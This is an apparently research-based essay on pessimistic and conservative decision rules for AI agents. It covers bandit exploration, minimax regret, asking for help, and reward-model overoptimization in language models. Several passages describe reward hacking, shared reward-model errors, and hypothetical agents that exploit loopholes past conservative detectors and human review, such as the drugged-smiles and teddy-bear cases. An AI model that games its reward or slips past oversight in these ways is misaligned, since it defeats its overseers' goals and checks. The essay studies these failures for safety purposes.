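An agent that judges unfamiliar options by the lowest value they might have will refuse some good ones along with the bad. This does little harm if the agent has a good familiar option and rarely meets a better one. It does more harm if the agent keeps refusing something much better, because it may never learn what an option is worth without trying it. If all its options are unfamiliar, pessimism may not help it choose between them.

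### The pot of gold

Alice's robot avoids an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. Her reward function gives it no information about either, so it assumes the worst about both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect robots will have to use their uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

The mistake of avoiding something useful is hard to notice. When a robot drives into lava, someone finds the wreck, but the records of a robot that avoids gold look normal, and after a year they contain no more information about gold than they did on the first day.

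### An arm that nobody has tried

Ni and colleagues built a very simple version of this problem. An agent chooses between two slot-machine arms, and each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and the agent's recorded data contain only pulls of that arm. The agent then gets 100 pulls of its own.

Ni and colleagues trained several models on the data. The models agreed that the recorded arm pays about 0.5 but disagreed about the untested arm, where the measured uncertainty was about ten times larger. A pessimistic agent subtracts λ times this uncertainty from its estimate for each arm. If the uncertainty is 0.03 for the recorded arm and 0.3 for the untested arm, and λ = 2, the recorded arm scores 0.5 − 0.06 = 0.44. The untested arm scores at most 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, even if the agent estimates that it always pays.

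The agent never pulls the untested arm, so it gets no new data about that arm, the penalty stays the same, and it makes the same choice for all 100 pulls. If the untested arm gives a reward with probability 0.9, the agent loses an average of 0.4 per pull, or 40 in total. The guarantees for pessimistic learning don't prevent this, because they limit the loss only relative to options that the records cover well.

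A Bayesian agent can do better because it considers what it might learn. Suppose it pulls the untested arm ten times and keeps using it only if it gives a reward at least six times. The agent loses about 4 units of reward if the arm's chance of giving a reward is 0.1, and gains about 40 if that chance is 0.9. In the simulations by Ni and colleagues, the Bayesian agent likewise collected slightly less reward than the pessimistic one when the untested arm was worse, and clearly more when it was better.

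Testing an unfamiliar bandit arm is worthwhile because a bad pull does little harm. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which or go back after trying one. If a third action brings a moderate reward forever, a cautious agent has good reason to take it, although it will never find out which of the other two was better.

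### Learning without a penalty

Ni and colleagues turned the Bayesian approach into a program called NEUBAY, which uses no pessimistic penalty. It trains 100 world models on the recorded data, then trains a policy in simulated runs, each using one model drawn at random. The policy can use everything that has happened so far in a run, so it can learn to adapt to whichever world it is in.

Without a penalty, the program needs another way to avoid overestimating untried actions. Similar programs usually simulate only a few steps and then add an estimate of all later rewards, and this estimate is the part most likely to be too high. NEUBAY continues each run until the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate of later rewards has 90% of its full weight after 10 steps but only 5% after 300. When Ni and colleagues ended the runs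 earlier, the average score on one set of walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to as low as 22.5.

They tested NEUBAY on 33 sets of recorded data from simulated robots, and it achieved a new best average score on seven. How well it did depended on the data:

| Recorded data | Number of datasets | NEUBAY among the best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderately varied | 7 | 5 |
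| Medium quality, narrow | 15 | 3 |

The best conservative methods still had higher average scores in all four groups of tasks. The gap was small for one group of walking and running robots (83.6 against 80.1) but large for a robot navigating a maze (64.9 against 28.8). In the mazes, narrow data made it hard to learn an accurate world model, and rewards were too rare to guide exploration. Ni and colleagues suggest bringing penalties back where safety is critical.

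Their results also depend on the agent seeing rewards. An agent that pulls an untested arm sees the reward, but one that makes carbon-14 diamond doesn't learn what the crystal is worth to the author unless she reacts.

### When every option is unfamiliar

In the slot-machine example, the pessimistic agent at least has an arm that pays 0.5. Sometimes an agent has no familiar option. Suppose it gives 99.99% of its probability to worlds that its goal doesn't cover, and assigns every outcome in those worlds a floor of −1. In the remaining 0.01%, the goal applies, and option A is worth 5 and option B is worth 3. The expected values are then

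A: 0.9999 × (−1) + 0.0001 × 5 = −0.9994

B: 0.9999 × (−1) + 0.0001 × 3 = −0.9996.

The agent picks A. Lowering the floor to −1,000 doesn't change this, because it lowers both values equally. The agent's choice depends entirely on a possibility it considers very unlikely, and it would still pick A if A flooded a city in the other 99.99% of cases. The strict pessimistic rule, which ignores probabilities, doesn't help either. Both options have a floor of −1, so the agent has no reason to avoid the flood.

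Arbital describes an extreme case involving AIXI, a theoretical agent that has far more computing power than any real machine and considers every program that could be producing its inputs. Suppose someone builds a version that considers only universes made of the atoms of pre-nuclear physics, and gives it the goal of maximizing diamond. Every hypothesis this version considers contains type-6 (carbon) atoms, so the program that counts them always works.

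In the real universe, the agent will see the results of quantum experiments. It can't conclude that atoms have nuclei, because none of its hypotheses contain any. Its simplest available explanation is that it lives in a universe of basic atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's camera. The agent then tries to maximize diamond in the universe outside that computer. Arbital says it isn't obvious what the agent would do. The agent would presumably care about the real world only as a means of influencing the imagined universe.

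An agent that accepts nuclear physics but gives every nuclear universe the same low value would behave the same way, because a constant value affects its choices no more than a probability of zero would. The low value doesn't make the agent cautious, since no action can make things worse by the agent's own measure.

To be cautious, the agent needs a separate lower bound on the value of each outcome in the nuclear world. For example, it could recognize that ordinary diamond counts as diamond under every plausible reading of "carbon", while carbon-14 diamond fails to count under at least one. But it first has to translate part of the goal into the new ontology, and the pessimistic rule doesn't include a method for this.

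A realistic agent would probably face this problem long before it discovered new physics. Arbital points out that such an agent wouldn't model everything atom by atom. It might soon find a more efficient way to represent diamonds, and its old definition might no longer fit.

### How often a situation is new

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* points out that an agent in the real world will probably never see exactly the same state twice. Suppose an agent describes its surroundings with 1,000 features, and each has an independent 0.1% chance per day of taking a value the agent has never seen. At least one feature will then take a new value on 63% of days. With 10,000 features, at least one will do so on all but about one day in 22,000.

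A strict coverage boundary admits a state only if nothing in it is new, so it would exclude almost every state and give nearly all options the floor value. More training would help only up to a point. Plaut argues that nobody can train an agent on every situation it will meet, partly because the world changes and some situations weren't possible during training.

His example is a robot that learned to make coffee on a surface that held only mugs and ingredients. One day the surface also holds a vase. The robot's training doesn't show whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. Under a strict boundary, the vase makes every option uncovered, so carefully making coffee around it gets the same floor as knocking it over. The robot can tell these options apart if it applies the floor only to what it changes, not to everything new in the scene. This works only if the new thing is safe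 to leave alone, which a gas leak is not.

### Penalties that grow with unfamiliarity

A designer can use a graded penalty instead of a strict boundary. If a robot loses 0.1 points for each unfamiliar thing it changes, a plan that changes two such things loses 0.2 points and a plan that changes thirty loses 3. The robot can then compare unfamiliar plans, and it may accept a little novelty for a large gain.

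Ni and colleagues tested adding penalties of different sizes to NEUBAY. They divided the uncertainty by its average in the recorded data, so that the same λ would mean roughly the same thing in different tasks.

| Penalty λ | Average score, walking and running (12 datasets) | Average score, mazes (4 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 4.2 |
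| 5 | 57.4 | 12.0 |

Small penalties hardly affected the average score for walking and running, while large ones reduced it. In the mazes, even the smallest penalty removed most of the score. The effect also varied widely between datasets. With a suitable penalty, the score on one dataset for a hopping robot rose from 54.2 to 105.8, but the tasks that benefited substantially each needed a different λ.

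As with Upadhyay's penalty, a designer has no recorded rewards for tuning λ in uncovered states. Like a constant floor, a graded penalty also cancels out when all the options are equally unfamiliar.

### Minimax regret

Minimax regret, the rule that picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, addresses the pot of gold more directly, because it counts a missed gain as a loss. In symbols, the agent solves

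min over π of max over w of [max over π′ of V_w(π′) − V_w(π)].

Here V_w(π) is the value of policy π under w, which can be any plausible world or reward function.

Suppose the slot-machine agent has only one pull, and the untested arm could pay with any probability from 0 to 1. The pessimistic agent picks the recorded arm because its worst-case chance of paying is 0.5, compared with 0 for the untested arm. But the largest regret is 0.5 for both arms, since the untested arm might always pay or never pay. If the agent flips a fair coin to choose, its largest regret falls to 0.25. An agent that minimizes its largest regret will therefore try the untested arm with probability 0.5.

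*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) applies this idea to training. *Goal misgeneralization* is when an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations because, in training, that goal led to nearly the same behavior as the intended one. In the paper's main example, a simulated mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. The mouse might learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese.

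Standard training maximizes the average reward over a fixed mix of mazes. Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of them, and the mouse can earn at most 1 in any maze. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it can produce this mouse, which will fail whenever the cheese is outside the corner.

Under minimax regret, an adversary chooses the mazes in which the mouse falls furthest short of what it could have earned. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary moves the cheese away from the corner. The mouse can see the whole maze, so a single policy can be optimal in every maze, and the lowest possible maximum regret is 0. A policy within 0.01 of this optimum loses at most 0.01 in any maze, even if the mix of mazes changes later.

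In the experiments, standard training produced misgeneralization in two of three tasks until about 10% of the training mazes distinguished the two goals. In the cheese task, every regret-based method succeeded when only 1% of the mazes did. The most advanced method, which used the exact best possible score for each maze, did well in all three tasks even when only one maze in 100,000 distinguished the goals. But when it had to estimate the best score from the mouse's own attempts, it did worse than standard training in the most complex task, where the mouse collected keys to open chests. High scores were rare in that task, so the method underestimated how far the mouse's score fell below the best possible one.

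Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested an adversary that picks the mazes with the lowest reward, as the pessimistic rule would. This adversary soon filled the training set with mazes in which the mouse earned nothing. In some, walls made the cheese impossible to reach, so every policy earned 0 and the mouse had nothing to learn. The mouse did badly even in ordinary mazes. A regret-based adversary gains nothing by picking an impossible maze, because the regret there is 0.

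The same property makes minimax regret unhelpful with a constant floor. If A and B are both worth −1 in almost every world, neither has any regret there, so the choice again depends on the unlikely worlds. This is reasonable in an impossible maze, where nothing the mouse does matters, but dangerous if the −1 only represents the agent's ignorance about a world where its actions matter a great deal.

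The method also needs a reliable reward for the intended goal in the rare mazes the adversary finds. It therefore helps when the goal covers such mazes but they rarely come up in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave goals that are underspecified in rare cases to future work.

### A safe fallback

An agent that can't reliably rank its options may still be able to stop. In one experiment that Plaut describes, 12 language models used software tools in 144 simulated tasks, and another language model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Average safety rose by 0.17 when the instructions only permitted quitting. It rose by 0.40 when the instructions listed situations that required quitting, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03.

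One of those situations was when the model couldn't rule out negative consequences for any possible next action. Taken literally, this condition would end almost every task, since hardly any action is certain to be harmless. The small loss of helpfulness suggests that the models applied it loosely. The experiment didn't test instructions that urged caution without mentioning quitting, so part of the improvement may have come from a general reminder about safety.

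An agent that stops may also never learn what would have happened if it had acted. *Learning When Not to Learn*, which Plaut summarizes, offers a compromise for an agent that can either act or abstain, where abstaining always earns 0. Acting in a fully familiar state earns a positive reward, and the reward for acting changes by at most L per unit of distance from that state. If the reward is 1 in the familiar state and L is 0.5, acting earns at least 0 up to a distance of 2 and loses at most 0.5 at a distance of 3.

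The agent explores within a certain radius and stops acting in areas that turn out badly. It always abstains beyond that radius, even though some of those states may be good. The radius is larger when the agent has more time left, because it can use what it learns for longer. Under these assumptions, and if the states it meets are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, its average loss per step compared with the best policy approaches zero.

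Pessimism needs an option known to be safe. A coffee robot can usually stop safely, but a driverless car on a highway or a surgical robot mid-operation may do serious harm by doing nothing. If the goal doesn't cover the results of stopping either, the agent needs information from someone else.

### Asking about what the goal left out

A strictly pessimistic agent won't give up any value to learn which kind of diamond the author wants, but an agent that minimizes regret will. If it makes ordinary diamond without asking, its largest regret is 2, because carbon-14 diamond might be worth 12 and ordinary diamond is worth 10. If it asks first, its only regret is the value it gave up to ask, so asking is better than making ordinary diamond without asking if that loss is less than 2.

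*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) compared the two rules in simulations where an agent asked about rewards and updated its plan after each answer. Plans that minimized the largest possible regret had much lower true regret than plans with the highest worst-case reward, although they took longer to compute. The agent could also use the largest possible regret to tell when it knew enough to stop asking.

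*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) studies which questions to ask when a goal mentions only part of the world. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch. It knows that it may change some features, such as its own position, and that it must not change certain others. It doesn't know whether it may change the rest, so it takes the strictly pessimistic view that changing them is forbidden until someone gives permission.

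The quickest route crosses a carpet and would make it dirty. The other routes go through a door, d2, which the robot can reach quickly by moving one of two boxes, b1 or b2, or more slowly by going around them. The room also has a third box, b3, and another door, d3. To find out which features are worth asking about, the robot first plans as if it were allowed to change everything, and the best plan crosses the carpet. It then treats the carpet as forbidden and plans again, and the new best plan moves b1 and goes through d2. Forbidding other combinations of features also produces a plan that moves b2. No best plan changes b3 or d3, so the robot never needs to ask about them.

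Zhang and colleagues then let the robot ask a single question about a limited number of features. For example, suppose it can ask about two, and it already knows a safe route that takes 20 minutes. The other routes take the following times:

| Route | Permission needed | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | carpet | 5 |
| Moving b1 | b1 and d2 | 8 |
| Moving b2 | b2 and d2 | 9 |
| Around the boxes | d2 | 12 |

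If the robot asks about b1 and d2, it may not learn that the carpet was allowed, and lose 15 minutes. If it asks about the carpet and b1, it may learn that it can move b1 but still lack permission to open d2. It would then take the safe route when an 8-minute one was available, and lose 12 minutes. If it asks about the carpet and d2, the most it can lose is 4 minutes, by going around the boxes when it could have moved b1. So it asks about the carpet and d2.

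In 1,500 simulated offices with ten carpets each, the algorithm always found a question with the smallest possible worst-case regret, and it was much faster than checking every question. Its advantage over simpler methods was largest when the robot could ask about only a few of many relevant features.

The robot needs a complete list of features and an accurate model of how its actions change them. It can ask whether the carpet may get dirty, even though the goal doesn't mention the carpet, because the carpet is on its list. But an agent whose ontology contains no neutrons can't ask about carbon-14.

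Sometimes the robot knows of no safe plan. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) describes a robot that then asks as few questions as possible, on average, until it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. If no safe plan exists, the person has to change the task or allow something she would rather forbid.

### Asking what to do

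An agent can also ask for an action instead of a value. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut et al.) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do at any step. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm but asks when it is in an unfamiliar state. It doesn't have to try an action to learn that the action is dangerous, so it can handle the Heaven or Hell problem if the mentor knows which action leads to Heaven.

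The main assumption is *local generalization*, which means that what the agent learns in one state is useful in another to the extent that the two are similar. Plaut and his co-authors define regret as the difference between the mentor's expected total reward and the agent's when both start from the same state. They prove that the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both approach zero over time.

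This could take a very long time. In a world where n numbers describe each state, the upper bound on total regret over T steps grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring constants. With n = 1, the bound on average regret falls to 1% of its starting level after 10⁸ steps. With n = 10, that takes 10⁴⁴ steps. Real agents could do better than this worst case, but describing a realistic state takes far more than ten numbers. The agent must also be able to measure exactly how similar two states are, which Plaut calls unrealistic.

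An agent that can ask for help still needs a fallback. Plaut expects one person to be able to supervise many agents if they ask only when necessary, but people may respond too slowly, so the agent must do something safe while it waits, such as taking no action. He also acknowledges that some companies may deploy agents without enough supervisors, and that the approach fails without a mentor.

### Who counts as the person to ask

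Asking its programmers for help works only if the agent can identify them. If it defines them using its old ontology, a change in its model of physics can make them as hard to identify as carbon.

A designer could instead define the programmers by the agent's inputs, for example as whoever types on a certain keyboard. But the agent would then obey anyone who took over the keyboard, and it might not recognize the programmers if they started using another one. Arbital suggests having the agent look for the people who caused its code to exist, and repeat the search whenever its model of the world changes. It notes that the whole design depends on any such definition.

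The critic of the diamond example expects the agent to relearn what a programmer is. This is a good reply when only the physics has changed. People who learn physics still recognize their friends by how they look and what they do, which new physics doesn't change.

The reply is less convincing when the facts are clear but the category isn't. The programmer may have retired, her company may have a new owner, or an AI system she trained may now answer her messages. The agent can know all this and still not know whose answer counts, just as it can know everything about carbon-14 and still not know whether to count it as carbon. It could apply the pessimistic rule to authority and act only when every plausible candidate agrees, but it would still need a safe fallback for when they disagree or none of them can answer.

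## Errors that a low value for unfamiliar states does not catch

A pessimistic agent lowers the value of states it recognizes as unfamiliar. It can still make serious mistakes if its goal is wrong about familiar states, or if every reward function it considers plausible overrates the same bad state. A bad state may also look familiar, either because the coverage boundary wrongly includes it or because the agent doesn't measure what has changed.

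Much of the evidence comes from language models. Developers often train a *reward model*, a program that scores answers by how likely people are to prefer them, and use its scores to improve a language model. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers to a question and a program picks the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model so that it writes higher-scoring answers. With either method, the scores can keep rising after the answers start getting worse, which researchers call *overoptimization* or *reward hacking*. One defense is to train several reward models and use their lowest score, or their average score minus a penalty for disagreement.

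### A goal that is wrong about familiar cases

When an agent is sure of a state's value, the lowest value it considers plausible is the same as its best guess, so pessimism gives no protection if that guess is wrong.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found an example in summaries of Reddit posts. The summaries people preferred in pairwise comparisons were slightly longer and copied slightly more from the post. The researchers trained five reward models on these comparisons and used their average score to train a language model. Its summaries became about twice as long, and a measure of copying also doubled.

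All five reward models had learned from ordinary summaries to score longer ones higher, so this bias did not make their scores differ. A small bias of this kind can have a large effect once a program optimizes the score. If a reward model adds 0.01 points per word, ten extra words add only 0.1 points, but 200 add 2, which may outweigh the penalty for a serious omission. A penalty for unfamiliar answers could keep the summaries from becoming much longer than any in the data, but the language model could still pad them up to that length.

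Weaker optimization reduces the damage, and one way to weaken it is to raise λ, the weight on the KL penalty for departing from the language model's original behavior. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show how the damage depends on λ. If the reward model overrates an answer by e, ideal training multiplies that answer's odds against an equally good, correctly rated one by exp(e/λ). For e = 1, the factor is 2.7 when λ is 1, 7.4 when λ is 0.5, and about 22,000 when λ is 0.1. However, a high λ holds back real improvements just as much, because an answer that really is better by 1 gets the same boost as one overrated by 1.

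Better information about familiar answers would address the cause. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that reward models usually learn which of two answers people prefer, but not by how much. A reward model can therefore fit people's choices perfectly and still be far off about how strong their preferences are. They suggest asking people for this information, but haven't tested whether it reduces reward hacking. It also wouldn't help if people strongly preferred the longer summaries for bad reasons.

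### Reward models that make the same mistake

Using several reward models protects against mistakes that only some of them make. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that taking the lowest score prevents overrating as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the answer. Suppose each of five reward models overrates 30% of bad answers. If their errors are independent, all five overrate the same bad answer only 0.24% of the time. If their errors have a common cause, this could happen 30% of the time, in which case the other four models would add no protection.

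Coste and colleagues tested this defense using a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of a human rater. The model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained groups of five much smaller reward models on its judgments. The members of each group learned from the same data but started from different random settings. In some tests, the researchers reversed 25% of the judgments, because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

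In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, using the lowest score from several reward models, or subtracting a penalty for their disagreement, led to no observed overoptimization. Averaging the scores did lead to overoptimization when some of the judgments were wrong. All three methods still beat a single reward model, by about 30% with correct judgments and up to about 75% with the faulty ones.

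In reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic methods reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which hurt performance significantly. During training with faulty judgments, the variance among the reward models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the language model optimized their average, but by only about 20% with the penalty. This suggests that without the penalty, the language model was finding answers that some of the reward models overrated.

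*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* shows that these methods all approximate the soft minimum with different values of κ. Taking the plain average corresponds to a very large κ, and taking the lowest score corresponds to a κ close to 0. Coste and colleagues got their best results in best-of-n sampling by subtracting half the variance, which corresponds to κ = 1. But no value of κ helps if every reward model makes the same mistake.

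Shared mistakes were less likely in the simulation than they would be with real people. The simulated person supplied the training judgments and graded the final answers, so any bias in its judgments counted as correct. Its wrong judgments were also random, whereas human raters may all favor longer answers.

#### How models trained alike share errors

Eisenstein and colleagues used human judgments and varied the reward models more. They trained a language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, then turned each trained model into five reward models for every task, which gave them 25 reward models of each size per task. On familiar data, the reward models were about equally accurate. For example, the largest ones predicted people's choices between summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

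Reward models disagreed more when they had to pick the best of many answers. Two reward models from different copies chose different summaries from a set of 16 more than half the time. Reward models from the same copy tended to overrate the same answers, and making them larger didn't solve the problem.

The researchers then used groups of five reward models to choose summaries. A larger reward model judged how often the chosen summary was better than one from the original language model:

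| How the program scored the summaries | Share judged better |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Average of five from the same copy | 87.3% |
| Average of five from different copies | 90% |

This is direct evidence that more varied models help. The pessimistic rules added little. Averaging the scores usually worked about as well as any other rule, and taking the lowest score was generally worse, although pessimistic rules had a slight advantage in choosing summaries with the smaller reward models.

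Even the more varied groups of reward models shared some errors. After reinforcement learning, about half of an assistant's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The reward models probably all gave high scores to summaries that contained little information and therefore few mistakes.

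Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Suppose the quality of a summary rises by about one point per sentence up to ten sentences, and the data contain nothing longer. Five straight lines that fit these data might have slopes between 0.9 and 1.1. For a summary of 50 sentences, they predict values from 45 to 55, so the floor is 45. If a summary that long is nearly worthless, the floor is far too high, because the plausible set contains only straight lines and none of them predicts the drop in quality.

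Shared errors can also affect the evaluation. The larger reward model that evaluated the summaries was trained on the same human judgments as the smaller ones. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead evaluated the summaries with a language model that hadn't been trained on those judgments, they found more reward hacking.

#### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared error

A 2026 proof by Monteiro Paes and colleagues helps explain these results. As a group of reward models grows, training on its average score gives results closer to those from training on the average of an unlimited number of similar models. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of reward models, so going from 5 models to 500 makes it about ten times smaller. But if the unlimited average is biased, adding models does not remove the bias.

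The models' scores can't reveal how large the shared error is, according to Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. They write each score as the answer's true quality plus an error:

rⱼ = q + eⱼ.

If we add any amount h to the quality q and subtract it from every error eⱼ, all the scores stay the same. Five scores of 8 could mean that the answer deserves an 8, or that it deserves a 3 and every judge overrates it by 5. Taking the lowest score gives 8 either way.

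Afrin and Shihab also calculate how many independent judges a group is worth. If there are J judges and their errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number is

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

In one test, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation between judges of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 1.8 independent ones.

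They also compared several scoring rules on grade-school math problems. Five judges scored 32 answers to each problem, and a program used the scores to pick one. The chosen answer was correct 10% of the time with the average score and 10.8% with either the lowest score or a penalty for disagreement. The difference was too small to be meaningful. The test used only 120 problems and a language model whose answers were correct just 3% of the time, but it gives no reason to prefer the pessimistic rules.

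*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) extends the lowest-score rule to language models that learn directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. The method trains several models on different parts of the data and takes the lowest of the rewards they imply. This protects against accidents in one part of the data, but a bias throughout the dataset will affect every model.

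*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more pessimistic training on fixed data led to more reward hacking when the language model later learned from new answers. The later stage used the average score from several reward models, and the language model quickly found answers that some of them, but not all, scored too highly.

Designers need information from outside the group to detect an error that all the judges share. A program can check the final answer to a math problem, but open-ended questions are harder to check. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside judges from different model families and found that their rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on math problems but −0.21 on open-ended questions. If outside judges disagree that much, it isn't clear which one designers should trust.

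Two outside checks can give a guarantee about the shared error, but only if their own errors are unrelated. Afrin and Shihab derived such a guarantee and tested it on 80 pairs of answers to math problems. It was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a precise one would need about 100,000 pairs.

### Loopholes inside the boundary

On Arbital, Yudkowsky warns that if designers rely on a conservative concept to control a powerful optimizer, the concept must have no loopholes. An agent that searches hard for the best option may find even a rare loophole.

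Suppose a detector rejects 99.99% of bad options. If an agent considers one bad option, the detector has only a 0.01% chance of missing it. But if the agent considers 100,000 bad options, the detector will miss about ten. The agent will choose one of them if it appears better than every good option.

The agent that gives people heroin to make them smile exploits a loophole of this kind. A conservative concept that requires smiles on real people who feel pleasure would keep the agent from filling the world with microscopic smiley faces. But the agent could still breed large numbers of people through ordinary pregnancy and drug them all. The plan as a whole is terrible, but each step resembles something that has happened before.

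Conservatism can still help when another safeguard has a loophole. Suppose a rule that limits side effects mistakenly allows the agent to turn everything within reach into pink cars. Taking apart stars for materials would still count as unusual, so a conservative planner wouldn't do it automatically.

One of Yudkowsky's two suggestions for making conservatism safer is for the agent to flag unusual steps and ask a person to check them before it acts. The person may not understand a step, or may stop paying attention after many false alarms. Review also can't catch a step that exploits a true loophole, because the agent classes it as ordinary and doesn't flag it. Arbital gives no evidence about how often reviewers would notice a dangerous step.

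His other suggestion is to treat an option as unusual if it is the only normal-looking one with a special property the agent is looking for. Suppose 1,000 possible burritos look normal, but only one would make people say it is the best food they have ever eaten. That burrito might contain an addictive drug, so the agent should count it as unusual. But every option is special in some way. One of the burritos has to be the tastiest, for example, and Yudkowsky notes that any event the agent plans is special because the agent planned it. The rule therefore needs a way to decide which special properties matter.

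#### Searching less hard

Weaker optimization makes an agent less likely to find a loophole. Suppose one in 10,000 answers contains a mistake that earns the highest possible score. Someone who reads one answer will almost never see it. But in a sample of 8,192 answers, there is a 56% chance that at least one contains the mistake, and best-of-n sampling will then pick such an answer.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyzed this problem. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss from best-of-n sampling, compared with a good policy, is at most about

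C/n + √(n·ε²),

ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. C measures how much likelier good answers need to become than they are in the language model's usual output, and ε is the reward model's typical error on that output. A larger n makes it easier to find a good answer, but also easier to find one that the reward model badly overrates. With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 0.84 for n = 20, 0.26 for n = 100 and 1.0 for n = 10,000.

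Their alternative sets the strength of optimization independently of the number of answers. The program sets a threshold t and gives each answer with score r a weight of (r − t)/β, or zero if r is below t. It chooses t so that the average weight is 1, then picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. Suppose four equally common answers have scores of 0, 0, 1 and 2. With β = 0.25, the program always picks the best one. With β = 1, it picks that answer 56% of the time.

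Best-of-n sampling can make an answer up to n times as likely as it was before. In the new method, β limits this factor however large n becomes. If the limit is 20, a mistake that appears in one in 10,000 answers can appear in at most 0.2% of the program's choices. Huang and colleagues proved that with the right β, the loss is at most about √(C·ε²), ignoring constants, or 0.04 in the example above. They also proved that no method with the same information can do much better in the worst case. But choosing the best β requires knowing C and ε, and the guarantee is weak if the reward model is often wrong about ordinary answers.

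Huang and colleagues tested their method on math and science questions and compared it with best-of-n sampling, which picked the best of 8,192 answers. With the weakest reward model, best-of-n sampling reduced one language model's accuracy on grade-school math by 5.6%, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. With a much stronger reward model, the improvements were similar, at 13.1% for best-of-n sampling and 12.4% for the new method. Many of the differences weren't statistically significant. They also chose the best β for each comparison but kept n fixed, which favored their method.

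### Changes that the agent doesn't measure

A new state can look normal in every quantity the agent checks. In a forum post, Stuart Armstrong imagines an AI system that runs a company and has learned from examples of good and bad decisions how to raise the company's share price. It develops semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, and gives prototypes to the shareholders. As the system planned, the government bans the product and the company closes, but the shareholders gain status from owning the only teddies in existence.

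This plan gives shareholders another kind of benefit in place of a high share price. A detector that monitors the share price would flag the price as unusual when it fell to zero. The plan also raises a question that the goal doesn't cover, which is whether it is right to create such creatures. If the teddies had been legal and popular, the company's share price and sales would have looked like those of any successful toy maker, and the detector would have had nothing unusual to flag. For the same reason, inverse reward design did worse in Lavaland when a classifier had no label for lava.

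The obvious remedy is to measure more of what matters. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested how much the choice of features affects a detector for language models. They trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features for typical answers to grade-school math problems. The network usually makes larger errors on unfamiliar answers, so they subtracted a multiple of its error from each answer's score. They then picked the best of 512 answers and measured accuracy on three tests:

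| Test | Score only | Score minus penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder math | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Varied reasoning problems | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three tests, even though the network had learned only from grade-school math. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked best. Yu and colleagues think the reward model had learned to favor superficial signs of quality, which misled it on difficult problems. They consider Huang and colleagues' method too conservative because it penalizes unusual answers whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them.

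The detector worked much better when its network learned to predict the reward model's features than when it learned to predict the output of a random network. In the same test with 512 answers, accuracy on grade-school math was 81.0% with the reward model's features and at most 74.9% with the random network. Networks that predicted the features more closely led to somewhat lower math accuracy, apparently because they could also predict the features of unfamiliar answers and so raised fewer warnings.

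In one example from Yu and colleagues, a long answer about laundry contained an arithmetic mistake but scored highest of 1,000 answers. With the penalty, it fell to 996th place. They think the detector flagged the answer as unusual because it didn't follow the required format. A wrong answer in the right format might have received little or no penalty.

These experiments support choosing features that are relevant to the task, but they don't test a boundary drawn around causes. In the teddy bear example, the agent's world model would have to represent the brain tissue and the possibility of suffering, not only sales and share prices. Human review could help even if the goal mentions neither the tissue nor the suffering, because a person who reads the plan may object to something she has never thought about. But if the plan says only that the company will make a new line of toys, she has no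 reason to object.

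## How pessimism can lead an agent to prevent change

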